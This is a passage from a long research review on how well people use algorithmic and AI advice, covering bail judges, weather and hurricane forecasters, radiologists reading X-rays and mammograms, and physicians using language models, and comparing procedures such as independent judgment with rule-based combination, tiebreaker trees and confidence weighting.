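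The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, which an average over all judges would have hidden. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to react less strongly to very salient events. Broken-leg knowledge, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, does exist in bail cases, but only a minority of judges use it well enough to outweigh the cases they wrongly treat as exceptions.

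### Weather forecasters and numerical guidance

Weather forecasters have worked with computer predictions for decades, and for much of that time they improved on them. In Murphy's early comparison of US forecasts, forecasters could consult the statistical forecasts they were later scored against. They were generally more skilful than the statistical forecasts at predicting rain and temperature 12 to 24 hours ahead, and about equal at 36 to 48 hours. For cloud cover, the statistical forecasts were better at every range. The human advantage was largest at short range, where forecasters can use observations that arrived after the computer's forecast.

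Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined a longer record from a US government forecasting center. They graded forecasts of at least an inch of rain in 24 hours by threat score, which is the number of correct forecasts of heavy rain divided by the number of times heavy rain was forecast, fell or both. Over about two decades, the center's next-day forecasts scored 20% to 40% higher than the two main American models. They scored 5% to 15% higher than the stronger European model. At the models' long-term rate of improvement, the American global model would have needed about 13 years to catch up with the forecasters.

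Part of this lead came from the forecasters having later information and several models to work with. They issued their forecasts five to seven hours after the American models' results arrived, and they could blend models, which by itself tends to reduce error. Novak and colleagues therefore added a tougher comparison, an automated forecast that combined many models by a fixed rule, corrected their biases and was ready an hour before the human forecast. In 2012 the forecasters did no better than this automated forecast at predicting an inch of rain. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, the official forecast was significantly worse than a bias-corrected version of the European ensemble, a set of model runs from slightly different starting conditions.

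The forecasters had some skill at recognising exceptions. When they changed a standard statistical temperature forecast by 8°F or more, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced its error by about 15%. Small changes reduced the error by about 5%, whereas small adjustments at the supply-chain companies often made forecasts less accurate. This is possibly because the weather forecasters also had better models than the one they were adjusting, so even a small change could add useful information. Novak and colleagues advised starting from the most skilful guidance and changing it only when confidence is high. They did not show that large changes to the best available guidance would help.

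### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The best hurricane model is now an AI system from Google DeepMind. It learned from historical weather and storm records instead of solving the physical equations of the atmosphere. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's errors with those of the center's official forecasts.

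| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

*Average errors in the forecast position of the storm in 2025, in nautical miles, from Cangialosi and colleagues.*

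In the Atlantic, the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official forecast's at one to three days ahead, but the official forecast was slightly better at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the model's advantage was largest at four and five days. There were only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same storms.

The model's lead continued in 2026. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that its track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. His figures cover the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined, up to September 6. In *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, Lowry (2026) found it still ahead in mid-October.

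This counts as failed advice only if the forecasters could see the model's prediction before issuing their own. The center issues each forecast three hours after the observation time it is based on, and many models finish running too late for that. For the 12:00 forecast, due at 15:00, forecasters may have only a model's 06:00 run, which they shift so that its predicted position for 12:00 matches the storm's actual position. The verification report for 2025 scores models in forms that were available in time, including DeepMind's adjusted output, labelled GDMI. The comparison leaves out the first storms of that season, for which DeepMind's model was missing.

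Forecasters almost certainly had the model's run throughout the 2026 season, though the evidence is indirect. Lowry's charts use the same GDMI label. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated that June, lists GDMI as a model and as part of the Center's standard track average. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) describes forecasters using it in October, as Hurricane Isaias approached Florida. They moved their track east towards the model's and said they were giving it extra weight, but one of their forecasts that day was still west of it. Isaias came ashore near Destin, close to where the model had predicted. On average, forecasters would have predicted tracks more accurately that season by copying the model.

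The obvious explanation is that forecasters gave the model too little weight, which may have been reasonable at first. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, 2025 was a season of experimentation in which forecasters began using AI models as they gained experience with them. The Atlantic results for 2025 also gave forecasters no reason to prefer the model at five days. But both the Q&A and the center's list of models still state that the official forecast is more accurate than any individual model, which was not true of most track forecasts in 2025.

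The forecasters were also aiming for steadiness. Evacuations are costly, and a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to act on, so the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such swings. Local 10 gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had much smaller average errors, but its predicted track jumped around, while the official track moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the 30% gap comes from this preference for steadiness. Researchers could estimate it by smoothing the model's successive forecasts until they are as steady as the official ones and comparing the errors again.

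Forecasters did better at predicting a storm's intensity, meaning its maximum wind speed. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the official intensity forecasts beat DeepMind's model at every range. In the Atlantic, the model had smaller errors at only three of the eight ranges, although Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it won at most of them. For Isaias, the center's director said its blended forecast predicted intensity better than the model. Forecasters had several good sources of intensity guidance, so DeepMind's model was not far ahead of the other sources they could blend with it. But as of early September, an automated blend that weights other models by their past performance and corrects their biases had produced the best intensity forecasts of 2026, ahead of both the forecasters and DeepMind.

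## Finding which fault is at work in trials of AI advice

Hurricane forecasters would have predicted tracks better in 2026 by copying the best model, but we can't tell from that comparison why they did worse than the model. They may have had little to add, used the model erratically or trusted it too little. Most trials of AI advice have the same problem, because they measure only how accurate people are with and without the advice.

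### A design that separates the explanations

A trial could tell the explanations apart by adding four things to the usual comparison:

- **Judgments without advice**, from the same people on the same cases, show what they knew before the AI contributed.
- **Repeated cases**, with the same advice each time, show how much of people's behaviour is noise.
- **Evidence that the AI lacks**, which people get for some cases and not for others, varies the overlap.
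- **A statistical benchmark** shows how accurate the best fixed combination of the unaided judgments and the AI's output would be on new cases.

Suppose radiologists' unaided ratings of severity correlate .50 with the truth (r_H) and an AI's ratings correlate .60 (r_AI). If the two sets of ratings have a correlation of ρ with each other, the best linear combination has an accuracy of

R = √[(r_H² + r_AI² − 2 r_H r_AI ρ) / (1 − ρ²)]

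With ρ = .30, the combination reaches .69, well above the AI's .60, but with ρ = .80 it only matches the AI. In that second case, overlap would be enough to explain why the radiologists can't beat the AI, and teaching them to weight its advice better could at most help them match it.

Now suppose that ρ is .30 but the radiologists' advised ratings correlate only .56 with the truth, a loss of .13. A regression of the advised ratings on the unaided ratings and the AI's output shows how much weight the radiologists gave each. If they gave 70% of the weight to their own rating and 30% to the AI's, applying those weights perfectly consistently would produce a correlation of .63. The best weights are about 42% for their own rating and 58% for the AI's. Trusting the AI too little therefore accounts for about .06 of the loss, and departures from the radiologists' own average weights account for the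 other .07.

Repeated cases show whether those departures are noise or follow a stable rule, such as trusting the AI only on certain kinds of scan. If they follow a stable rule, that rule does more harm than good.

Repeating the unaided judgments is also worthwhile, because noise makes a single answer less accurate than the judge's knowledge would allow, which lowers the benchmark. If two unaided ratings of the same scan correlate .70, removing the noise would raise the radiologists' own accuracy from .50 to .60 and the benchmark from .69 to .73.

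Varying the AI's evidence can reveal double counting. People should gain more confidence when an AI with separate evidence agrees with them than when an equally accurate AI agrees after reading the same scan they did. If their confidence rises equally in both cases, they are ignoring the overlap in evidence.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| The best statistical combination is no better than the better of the human and the AI alone | Overlap |
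| The combination is better, but people answer the same case and advice differently each time | Inconsistent weighting |
| Changing the average weight on the AI would recover most of the loss | Too much or too little trust |
| Changing the average weight would recover little, but a better rule for when to follow the AI would recover a lot | Trust in the wrong cases |
| Confidence rises as much when the AI repeats known evidence as when it adds new evidence | Double counting |

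### Radiologists with and without AI and patient history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray to give a probability for each condition. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's history, or both. The history, which the AI lacked, included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

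The experiment had three versions:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of a patient.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

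The AI had an AUC of .85, meaning an 85% chance of giving a higher probability to a random case with the condition than to a random case without it. It outperformed 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own reports, made with the history but without the AI, raised the AUC to .88. The reports therefore contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. But the two overlapped enough to leave little room for improvement over the AI, though there was much more room for improvement over the typical radiologist.

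Patient history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's yes-or-no verdict by 4.0%. The AI's predictions had no significant effect on average, with or without the history. They did bring the radiologists' answers 18% closer to the AI's, so the radiologists were not ignoring it. Advice helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and when the radiologist had been unsure. It made their answers worse when the AI was unsure and when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent.

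The way the study measures accuracy could explain some of that harm, but probably not all of it. Suppose a patient really has a 40% chance of a condition. A radiologist who reports 10% will be off by .42 on average, while one who correctly reports 40% will be off by .48. A radiologist who rightly becomes less certain can therefore look less accurate. But Agarwal and colleagues also simulated an ideal reasoner on the same cases, and the AI's predictions made that reasoner more accurate by the same measure.

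### Underweighting and neglected dependence

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers used a model of how people update probabilities. The odds of a condition are its probability divided by the probability that it is absent. The model is

log(odds with AI) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the condition than if not. An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the AI evidence given what their own reading already shows. Someone who neglects dependence treats the AI's prediction as if it came from a separate source.

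The version of the model with neglected dependence fitted the radiologists' answers much better than the versions without it. Its estimates were b = .26 and d = .88, so the radiologists greatly underweighted the AI and slightly underweighted their own reading.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a prediction that, across all patients, is six times as common among those with the condition as among those without it. If this evidence were independent of the radiologist's reading, the probability should rise to 60%. With the estimated weights, it rises to 32%.

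But the AI has looked at the same X-ray as the radiologist, so its prediction may be high for an average patient but low for a patient whose X-ray looks like this one. If, given what the radiologist has already seen, the prediction is 0.8 times as likely with the condition as without it, the probability should fall to 17%. A radiologist who neglects dependence raises it to 32% instead.

The researchers sorted readings by what neglecting dependence would do to them.

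| Effect of neglecting dependence | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −.095 | −.208 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +.032 | −.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +.042 | −.085 |

*Effects of seeing the AI's predictions, from Agarwal and colleagues. Error is the average gap from the panel's verdict, and negative values are improvements.*

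The observed changes, weighted by their shares, average about +.002, so they almost cancel out. Ideal use of the advice would have reduced the average error by about .08, from about .22. The radiologists therefore gained none of the improvement available from combining the advice properly.

In the model, someone who only underweights the AI gains too little from it but never ends up worse off. Harm requires a second mistake, which here is neglected dependence. As in the overlap model, underweighting may have protected the radiologists by limiting how far they shifted their judgments in the wrong direction.

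This is the best available evidence that double counting affects professionals using a real AI, but it depends on the model. Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they had to assume that the probabilities a radiologist reported for a patient's various conditions captured all the information that the radiologist and the AI both got from the X-ray.

The experiment can't show how much accuracy the radiologists lost through inconsistency. None of them read the same patient twice in the same condition, so a change between readings could come from the new information or from noise. The researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case to keep this noise from distorting their estimates of b and d, but that doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost to it. Repeating each condition for a few patients would have let them estimate the loss.

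The average also hides differences between the radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would improve. Radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more, according to a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin that Agarwal and colleagues cite.

### Relying too much or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two kinds of misplaced trust. They look at cases where the person's unaided answer differs from the AI's, and define reliance as the share of these in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare four scores:

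- The **baseline** is the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
- The **benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the human's and the AI's answer in each case.
- The **restricted benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- **Actual performance** is the real person's score with advice.

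The losses are

reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − actual) / (benchmark − baseline)

In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the radiologists were right on 800 alone, the AI on 900 and the radiologists with advice on 850. If their errors are independent, the radiologists and the AI disagree on 260 scans, and the AI is right on 180 of those. The baseline is 900, and someone who always knew which answer to choose would score 980. Suppose the radiologists reached 850 by following the AI on 130 disagreements chosen at random. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it on only 130 disagreements would score 930. The reliance loss is 50/80, or about .63, and the discrimination loss is 80/80, or 1.

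But a low reliance loss is not always a good sign. If the radiologists followed the AI on 180 disagreements, still choosing at random which ones, the reliance loss would be zero and they would score about 869. If they followed it on every disagreement, the reliance loss would rise to 1, but they would score 900. The "appropriate" level of reliance suits only someone who can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

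Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from seeing their answers. The experiment therefore had little chance of finding complementarity, however well people used the advice. Overlap would produce this result in the separating design, but the participants' answers may instead have added little because they were poor.

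The second was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants. On law school admission questions, people with AI advice did better than people or the AI alone, but still fell far short of the benchmark. Nearly all of this loss was discrimination loss, which means they followed the AI on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it slightly more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this caused very little of the loss.

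The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. With advice, their probabilities scored better than those of people without it, but their yes-or-no answers scored about the same. People can therefore use advice to make better estimates, then lose the benefit when they turn those estimates into decisions. A trial that records only decisions would miss this fault.

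The benchmark probably exaggerates discrimination loss. Every question in such an experiment is different, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to the results effectively knows in advance who will be right, which no real person could. Guo and colleagues' conclusions held when they used a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases. Discrimination loss also doesn't separate random trust from trust that is consistently wrong, because the experiments contained no repeated cases.

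### How far people fall short of the best use of advice

The dot-motion experiments by Zonca and colleagues measure the gap between actual and best use of advice on every trial. The benchmark for best use is a statistical model that starts with no information about the participant or the adviser. It updates on the same feedback the participant receives and calculates the most probable answer from both judgments and both confidence ratings. Unlike a benchmark fitted to the results afterwards, it uses no information that the participant lacks.

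In the experiment where people learned only from feedback, the gap was largest with the most accurate adviser, at 12 points. It was 8 points with the adviser whose confidence best tracked its accuracy and 4 points with one that matched the participant in every respect. There was almost no gap with a less accurate adviser or one whose confidence was uninformative.

Telling participants how accurate they and each adviser were hardly changed the gap, so the main fault was in how people combined the information. They adjusted too little for differences in accuracy between themselves and the adviser. They responded nearly as strongly as they should have to changes in their own confidence, but much too weakly to changes in the adviser's.

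The third of participants who came closest to the benchmark improved by 13 points on average after advice, while the third who were furthest from it gained only 0 to 2 points with most advisers and lost 4 points with the inaccurate one. Choosing between one's own answer and an adviser's requires knowing when to doubt one's own, and people used advice better when their confidence was a good guide to whether they were right, even after the researchers controlled for their accuracy. This fits the finding that radiologists with realistic views of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

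*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compares people's performance with that of several models of how a person and an automated aid might work together. People performed most like the two least efficient models and well below the statistical ideal. They did about as well with a yes or no from the aid as with a graded judgment. A graded judgment shows how strong the aid's evidence is, so people apparently gained little from this kind of information, which participants in the dot-motion experiments also underused.

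In both of these tasks, the human and the aid judge a simple stimulus, and the researchers control the aid's errors. That makes the benchmark trustworthy, but the tasks provide little evidence about the overlap between a human and a real AI.

### Giving people evidence that the AI lacks

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, vary the source of complementarity. They distinguish information asymmetry, where the human and the AI have different evidence, from capability asymmetry, where they have the same evidence but process it differently. A radiologist who has met the patient has an information advantage over an AI that sees only the scan. Two readers of the same scan can make different mistakes because their skills differ.

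They also divide the possible gain into two parts. The inherent part is the gain from choosing the better of the person's and the AI's estimates, and the collaborative part is the further gain from reaching an answer better than either. Suppose a house is worth $300,000, a person estimates $280,000 and an AI estimates $330,000. Choosing the person's estimate leaves an error of $20,000, while averaging the two gives $305,000, an error of only $5,000.

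In the first experiment, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI trained on tables of data, and could also look at a photograph that the AI did not have. In the second, people classified images with help from AI models whose strengths differed from theirs by different amounts. Both kinds of asymmetry increased the potential for complementarity, mainly its inherent part, and also increased what people achieved. In both experiments, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

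These results support overlap as an explanation for many of the failures elsewhere. When researchers reduced it, people used some of the new potential for improvement without special training. But in the radiology experiment, patient history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked, and the AI still didn't help them on average. A house photograph may be easier to treat as separate evidence than a patient history, which the radiologist reads alongside the same X-ray the AI has processed.

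### Lens model studies of automated aids

Researchers in aviation and military systems used the lens model to study automated aids long before the current experiments with AI. In *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, Bisantz and Pritchett (2003) examined how people judged whether aircraft were about to collide. They used an n-system lens model, which can include several judges of the same cases, to compare people with the algorithms that might warn them.

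The comparison works like the ordinary lens model equation, but with an algorithm's output in place of the truth. If R_H and R_A show how well the cues predict the person's and the algorithm's judgments, the correlation between the two is

r_HA = G R_H R_A + C √(1 − R_H²) √(1 − R_A²)

Here G is how closely the person's weighting of the cues matches the algorithm's, and C is the agreement that the listed cues can't explain. This breakdown helps to diagnose overlap, because people can disagree with an algorithm for reasons that add nothing useful. Suppose someone uses exactly the same weights as a formula but has a consistency of only .80. Their judgments will correlate .80 with the formula's, and all of the disagreement will be noise, though a researcher might take it as a sign that the person has something to add.

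Bisantz and Pritchett used the lens model to reanalyse an existing experiment and found the same main effects of display design as a conventional analysis. They also identified which information people had relied on, and where their judgments did and did not resemble the algorithms'. Horrey, Wickens and colleagues (2006) later applied the lens model to displays that guide attention to important cues and to aids that suggest a diagnosis.

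*Trust, automation and feedback* extends the lens model to a person who bases a judgment partly on an aid's output, so that lens model measures of the aid can be given to the person as information. Seong and Bisantz (2008), in *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust*, tested this in an aircraft identification task with aids of varying quality. Some participants received lens model feedback about how the aid made its judgments and how well it performed. They did significantly better, their trust followed the aid's quality more closely, and they could compensate for a poor aid.

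That result suggests that people misplace their trust partly because they don't know how an aid works. It seems to conflict with the dot-motion experiments, where telling people about the adviser barely helped. That may be because participants received summary figures on accuracy and confidence, which don't show which cases the adviser gets wrong. A description of how an aid uses each cue can help someone recognise the cases where it is likely to fail. Comparing both kinds of information in one experiment would test this explanation.

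### Physicians and forecasters with language models

The best-known trial of a language model with physicians is now dated because it used GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

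The trial can't identify the cause of this result, although people often cite it as evidence that physicians distrust good advice. The physicians did not first diagnose the same cases without help, so nobody can calculate how much a combination of their judgment and the model's could have achieved. They also had to query the model themselves, while the researchers tested it alone by giving it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. Some physicians may therefore have received worse advice than the score for GPT-4 alone implies, and that loss would have arisen before they decided whether to trust the advice.

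The written cases also removed an advantage that physicians may have in a clinic, where they can examine the patient and notice things that nobody writes down. The physicians and the model could read the same text, so any complementarity had to come from different skills.

A follow-up study by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested decisions about treatment and further care. The 92 physicians scored about 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 clearly helped, but the scores don't show how. Physicians could have matched the model by copying it, or by correcting some of its mistakes and rejecting an equal number of its good suggestions.

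In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) had 25 physicians think aloud while treating complex cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The interfaces offered eight kinds of AI information, such as unusual features of the case, what other clinicians had done and a recommended plan. How much physicians valued a piece of information depended partly on whether it complemented what they already knew. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues also note that clinicians often complain when existing warning systems alert them to patients they are already aware of.

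Those complaints are evidence of overlap in real hospitals. They also suggest that overlap may occur because an AI is most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need the least help. But how useful physicians find advice may not match how much it improves their accuracy, and a think-aloud study can't measure the difference. People may also believe they already knew what was in a warning because it seems obvious once they have seen it.

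*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, varied the quality of the advice that 991 people could get from a language model while forecasting future events. One assistant was instructed to follow the practices of expert forecasters, and another to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used a weaker model that made no numerical predictions. In the main analysis, both assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter over the control group.

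If people had judged the advice well, the good assistant should have helped noticeably more than the bad one. It did so only in an exploratory analysis that left out one unusual question. The simplest explanation for the main result is that both assistants gave useful information, whatever their instructions. People may also have ignored the bad assistant's worst advice, which would be a sign of selective reliance. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing each person's forecast before the conversation and the forecast the assistant gave. The assistants are also hard to compare because there were so few questions that a single one can change the result.

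### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest success for AI assistance comes from a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the full results, screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Interim results had shown that AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

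This trial is much better evidence of practical benefit than a laboratory experiment, because the radiologists were screening real patients and the researchers followed the women to find interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The detection figures are shares of all the cancers found in each group. For every 100 cancers in the standard group, 74 were found at screening and 26 appeared later as interval cancers. If the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, it had about 23, and a detection rate of 80.5% implies about 95 found at screening. Screening with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers for every three interval cancers it prevented. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them early may still have helped, but others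 might never have caused harm.

Advice to radiologists was only one part of the procedure the trial tested. The AI also gave each scan a risk score, which determined how many radiologists read it. Most scans had low scores and went to one radiologist instead of two, while those with the highest scores still went to two. The advice came from the AI marking suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

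Any of these changes could have improved detection. A radiologist who knows that a scan is in the high-risk group may search it more carefully, even without looking at the marks. Radiologists who read fewer scans may have more attention for each. The marks may also reveal cancers the radiologist would have missed, which is the benefit advice is supposed to bring. The trial also can't show complementarity in the strict sense, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

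Researchers could isolate the effect of advice by taking scans that the AI has already assigned to one or two radiologists and randomly varying whether the radiologists see its score, its marks, both or neither. Showing them some scans twice would measure their consistency. Comparing their answers with the best combination of an unaided reading and the AI's score would show whether the advice contained useful information that they did not use.

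## Ways of combining human and AI judgments that do better

Several remedies for failed advice change the procedure, as the Swedish screening trial did, instead of trying to make people better at using advice. They change the order in which people and the AI judge a case, or the rule for combining their answers.

### Judging first and combining by rule

A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't anchor on it or count the same evidence twice. If a fixed rule then merges the two answers, nobody has to decide how far to trust the AI in each case. The simplest form of this mechanical combination is an average. In the previous section's severity example, radiologists who saw the AI's ratings reached an accuracy of .56. An equal average, in standard units, of their unaided ratings (.50) and the AI's (.60), which correlated .30 with each other, would reach

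(.50 + .60) / √(2 + 2 × .30) = .68

The best weights would reach .69, so the hospital would gain little by estimating them. But if the two sets correlated .80, the average would reach only .58, slightly worse than the AI alone. Taking the human judgment first prevents double counting, but it doesn't reduce the overlap. It also takes time, because someone has to judge every case in full without help.

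A yes and a no have no useful average. For these decisions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a tiebreaker. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, the accuracy of this procedure is

p_H p_AI + p_H² (1 − p_AI) + (1 − p_H) p_AI p_H

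The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. For the earlier 1,000 scans, where radiologists are right on 80% and the AI on 90%, the terms give 720 + 64 + 144 = 928 correct readings, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 850 for the advised radiologists. This requires a second reading of the 260 disputed scans.

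Rearranging the formula shows when the confirmation tree beats the AI alone:

(p_H / (1 − p_H))² > p_AI / (1 − p_AI)

The tree beats the AI when the square of the human odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. Radiologists who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the tree is better until the AI's odds pass 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. For people who are right 60% of the time, the limit is an AI accuracy of 69%. These limits are lower when the humans and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If the radiologists were also wrong on all 100 cases the AI got wrong, the tree would score about 889, less than the AI.

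Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, which covered skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

### The tiebreaker compared with ordinary advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the same procedure with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The pooled advantage was 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

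The tree did better because second people agreed with the AI more readily than advised people changed their minds. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time, while advised people adopted it only 34% of the time. Second people were worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes, doing so 47% of the time compared with 80% for advised people. The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, the tree was more accurate overall. If those two differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear for an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

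The comparison is somewhat unfair to advice, because the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised people worked alone. Some of the gain may come from the extra human judgment rather than from keeping the judgments independent. A fairer test would give advised people a second person's judgment in the same share of cases. The researchers also built the trees from answers people had already given. A real tiebreaker would probably know the case was in dispute, and might judge it differently.

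The procedure fails when people are close to guessing. In the hotel review dataset, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula predicts about 70% for the tree, because the second person, who settles disagreements, is right only about half the time. *Beyond AI advice* also compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people saw explanations. The tree was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse were all on hotel reviews. Three of the 11 where it was better were also on hotel reviews, but they are not evidence against explained advice, because people in those conditions saw highlighted words or example reviews without the AI's answer.

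The tiebreaker's accuracy matters a great deal. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third broke ties. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, the tree was 1 to 3 points worse than advice. The 17-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers ranked people on the same answers they then used to break ties. Still, a hospital could reasonably reserve its senior radiologists for disputed scans, which are a minority.

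### Weighting answers by confidence

A tiebreaker costs labour, and the tree ignores how sure anyone is. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, use both sides' confidence and need only one person. They give each answer a positive or negative sign, depending on the option chosen, and multiply it by the judge's confidence. A logistic regression on past cases then finds a weight for each judge. In outline, with x for signed confidence, the rule is

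log odds of option A = β_H x_H + β_AI x_AI

When the AI is unsure, the rule can choose the human's answer even if the human has less weight. Suppose the fitted weights are 2 for the human and 4 for the AI. The AI chooses A with a confidence of 0.2, and the human chooses B with a confidence of 0.8. The sum is 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8, so the rule chooses B and gives it a probability of 69%. If the AI's confidence were 0.6, the rule would choose A with the same probability.

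Yáñez and colleagues tested the rule on a task in which neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the scientists, but adding a scientist's answer improved every team of one, two or three models. A model gained more from a human partner than from another model, because the models tended to find the same items difficult. Without the confidence ratings, human-model teams were no longer reliably better than models alone.

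The result depends on people and the AI performing at similar levels. Yáñez and colleagues deliberately avoided the best models and the test items on which people would find it harder to match the AI, because a person can add little to a far better AI. Llama 2 is also several generations old. Adding a person gave similar gains in a second task, classifying distorted images, but the confidence ratings made no difference there because the image classifiers' confidence was almost always high.

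The method needs past cases with known answers, which a radiology department may not have. It also needs confidence that rises and falls with accuracy. In the first study of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, neither people nor the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard were very good at being more confident when they were right, though the task may have been hard.

### AI that supplies what the judge lacks

Developers could also reduce the overlap by training an AI to improve the combined answer, even if its own answers get worse. In the earlier tumour example with correlated errors, no combination could beat the AI's own average squared error of 1.00. If the AI's errors were slightly larger, at 1.1 mm instead of 1 mm, but independent of the radiologist's, combining the two answers could reduce the average squared error to 0.93.

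That is a modest gain for such difficult engineering. Developers would need many unaided human judgments to learn what people miss, and an AI fitted to one group of radiologists might suit another group less well. Byun and Wilder's contrarian prompts made a model's errors less like people's but barely improved the combined forecast.

### Fixed weights and limited adjustments

Setting the weight of each cue once and using the same weights in every case removes inconsistency. Experts can still help set the rule by choosing the cues and deciding whether each one raises or lowers the prediction and roughly how much it counts. The exact weights matter little if these choices are sensible. The rule can also include the expert's own rating, made before seeing the AI's, to keep what only the expert knows. However, a fixed rule applies any misconception built into it to every case, and it can't make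 an exception when a rare fact should override the rule's result.

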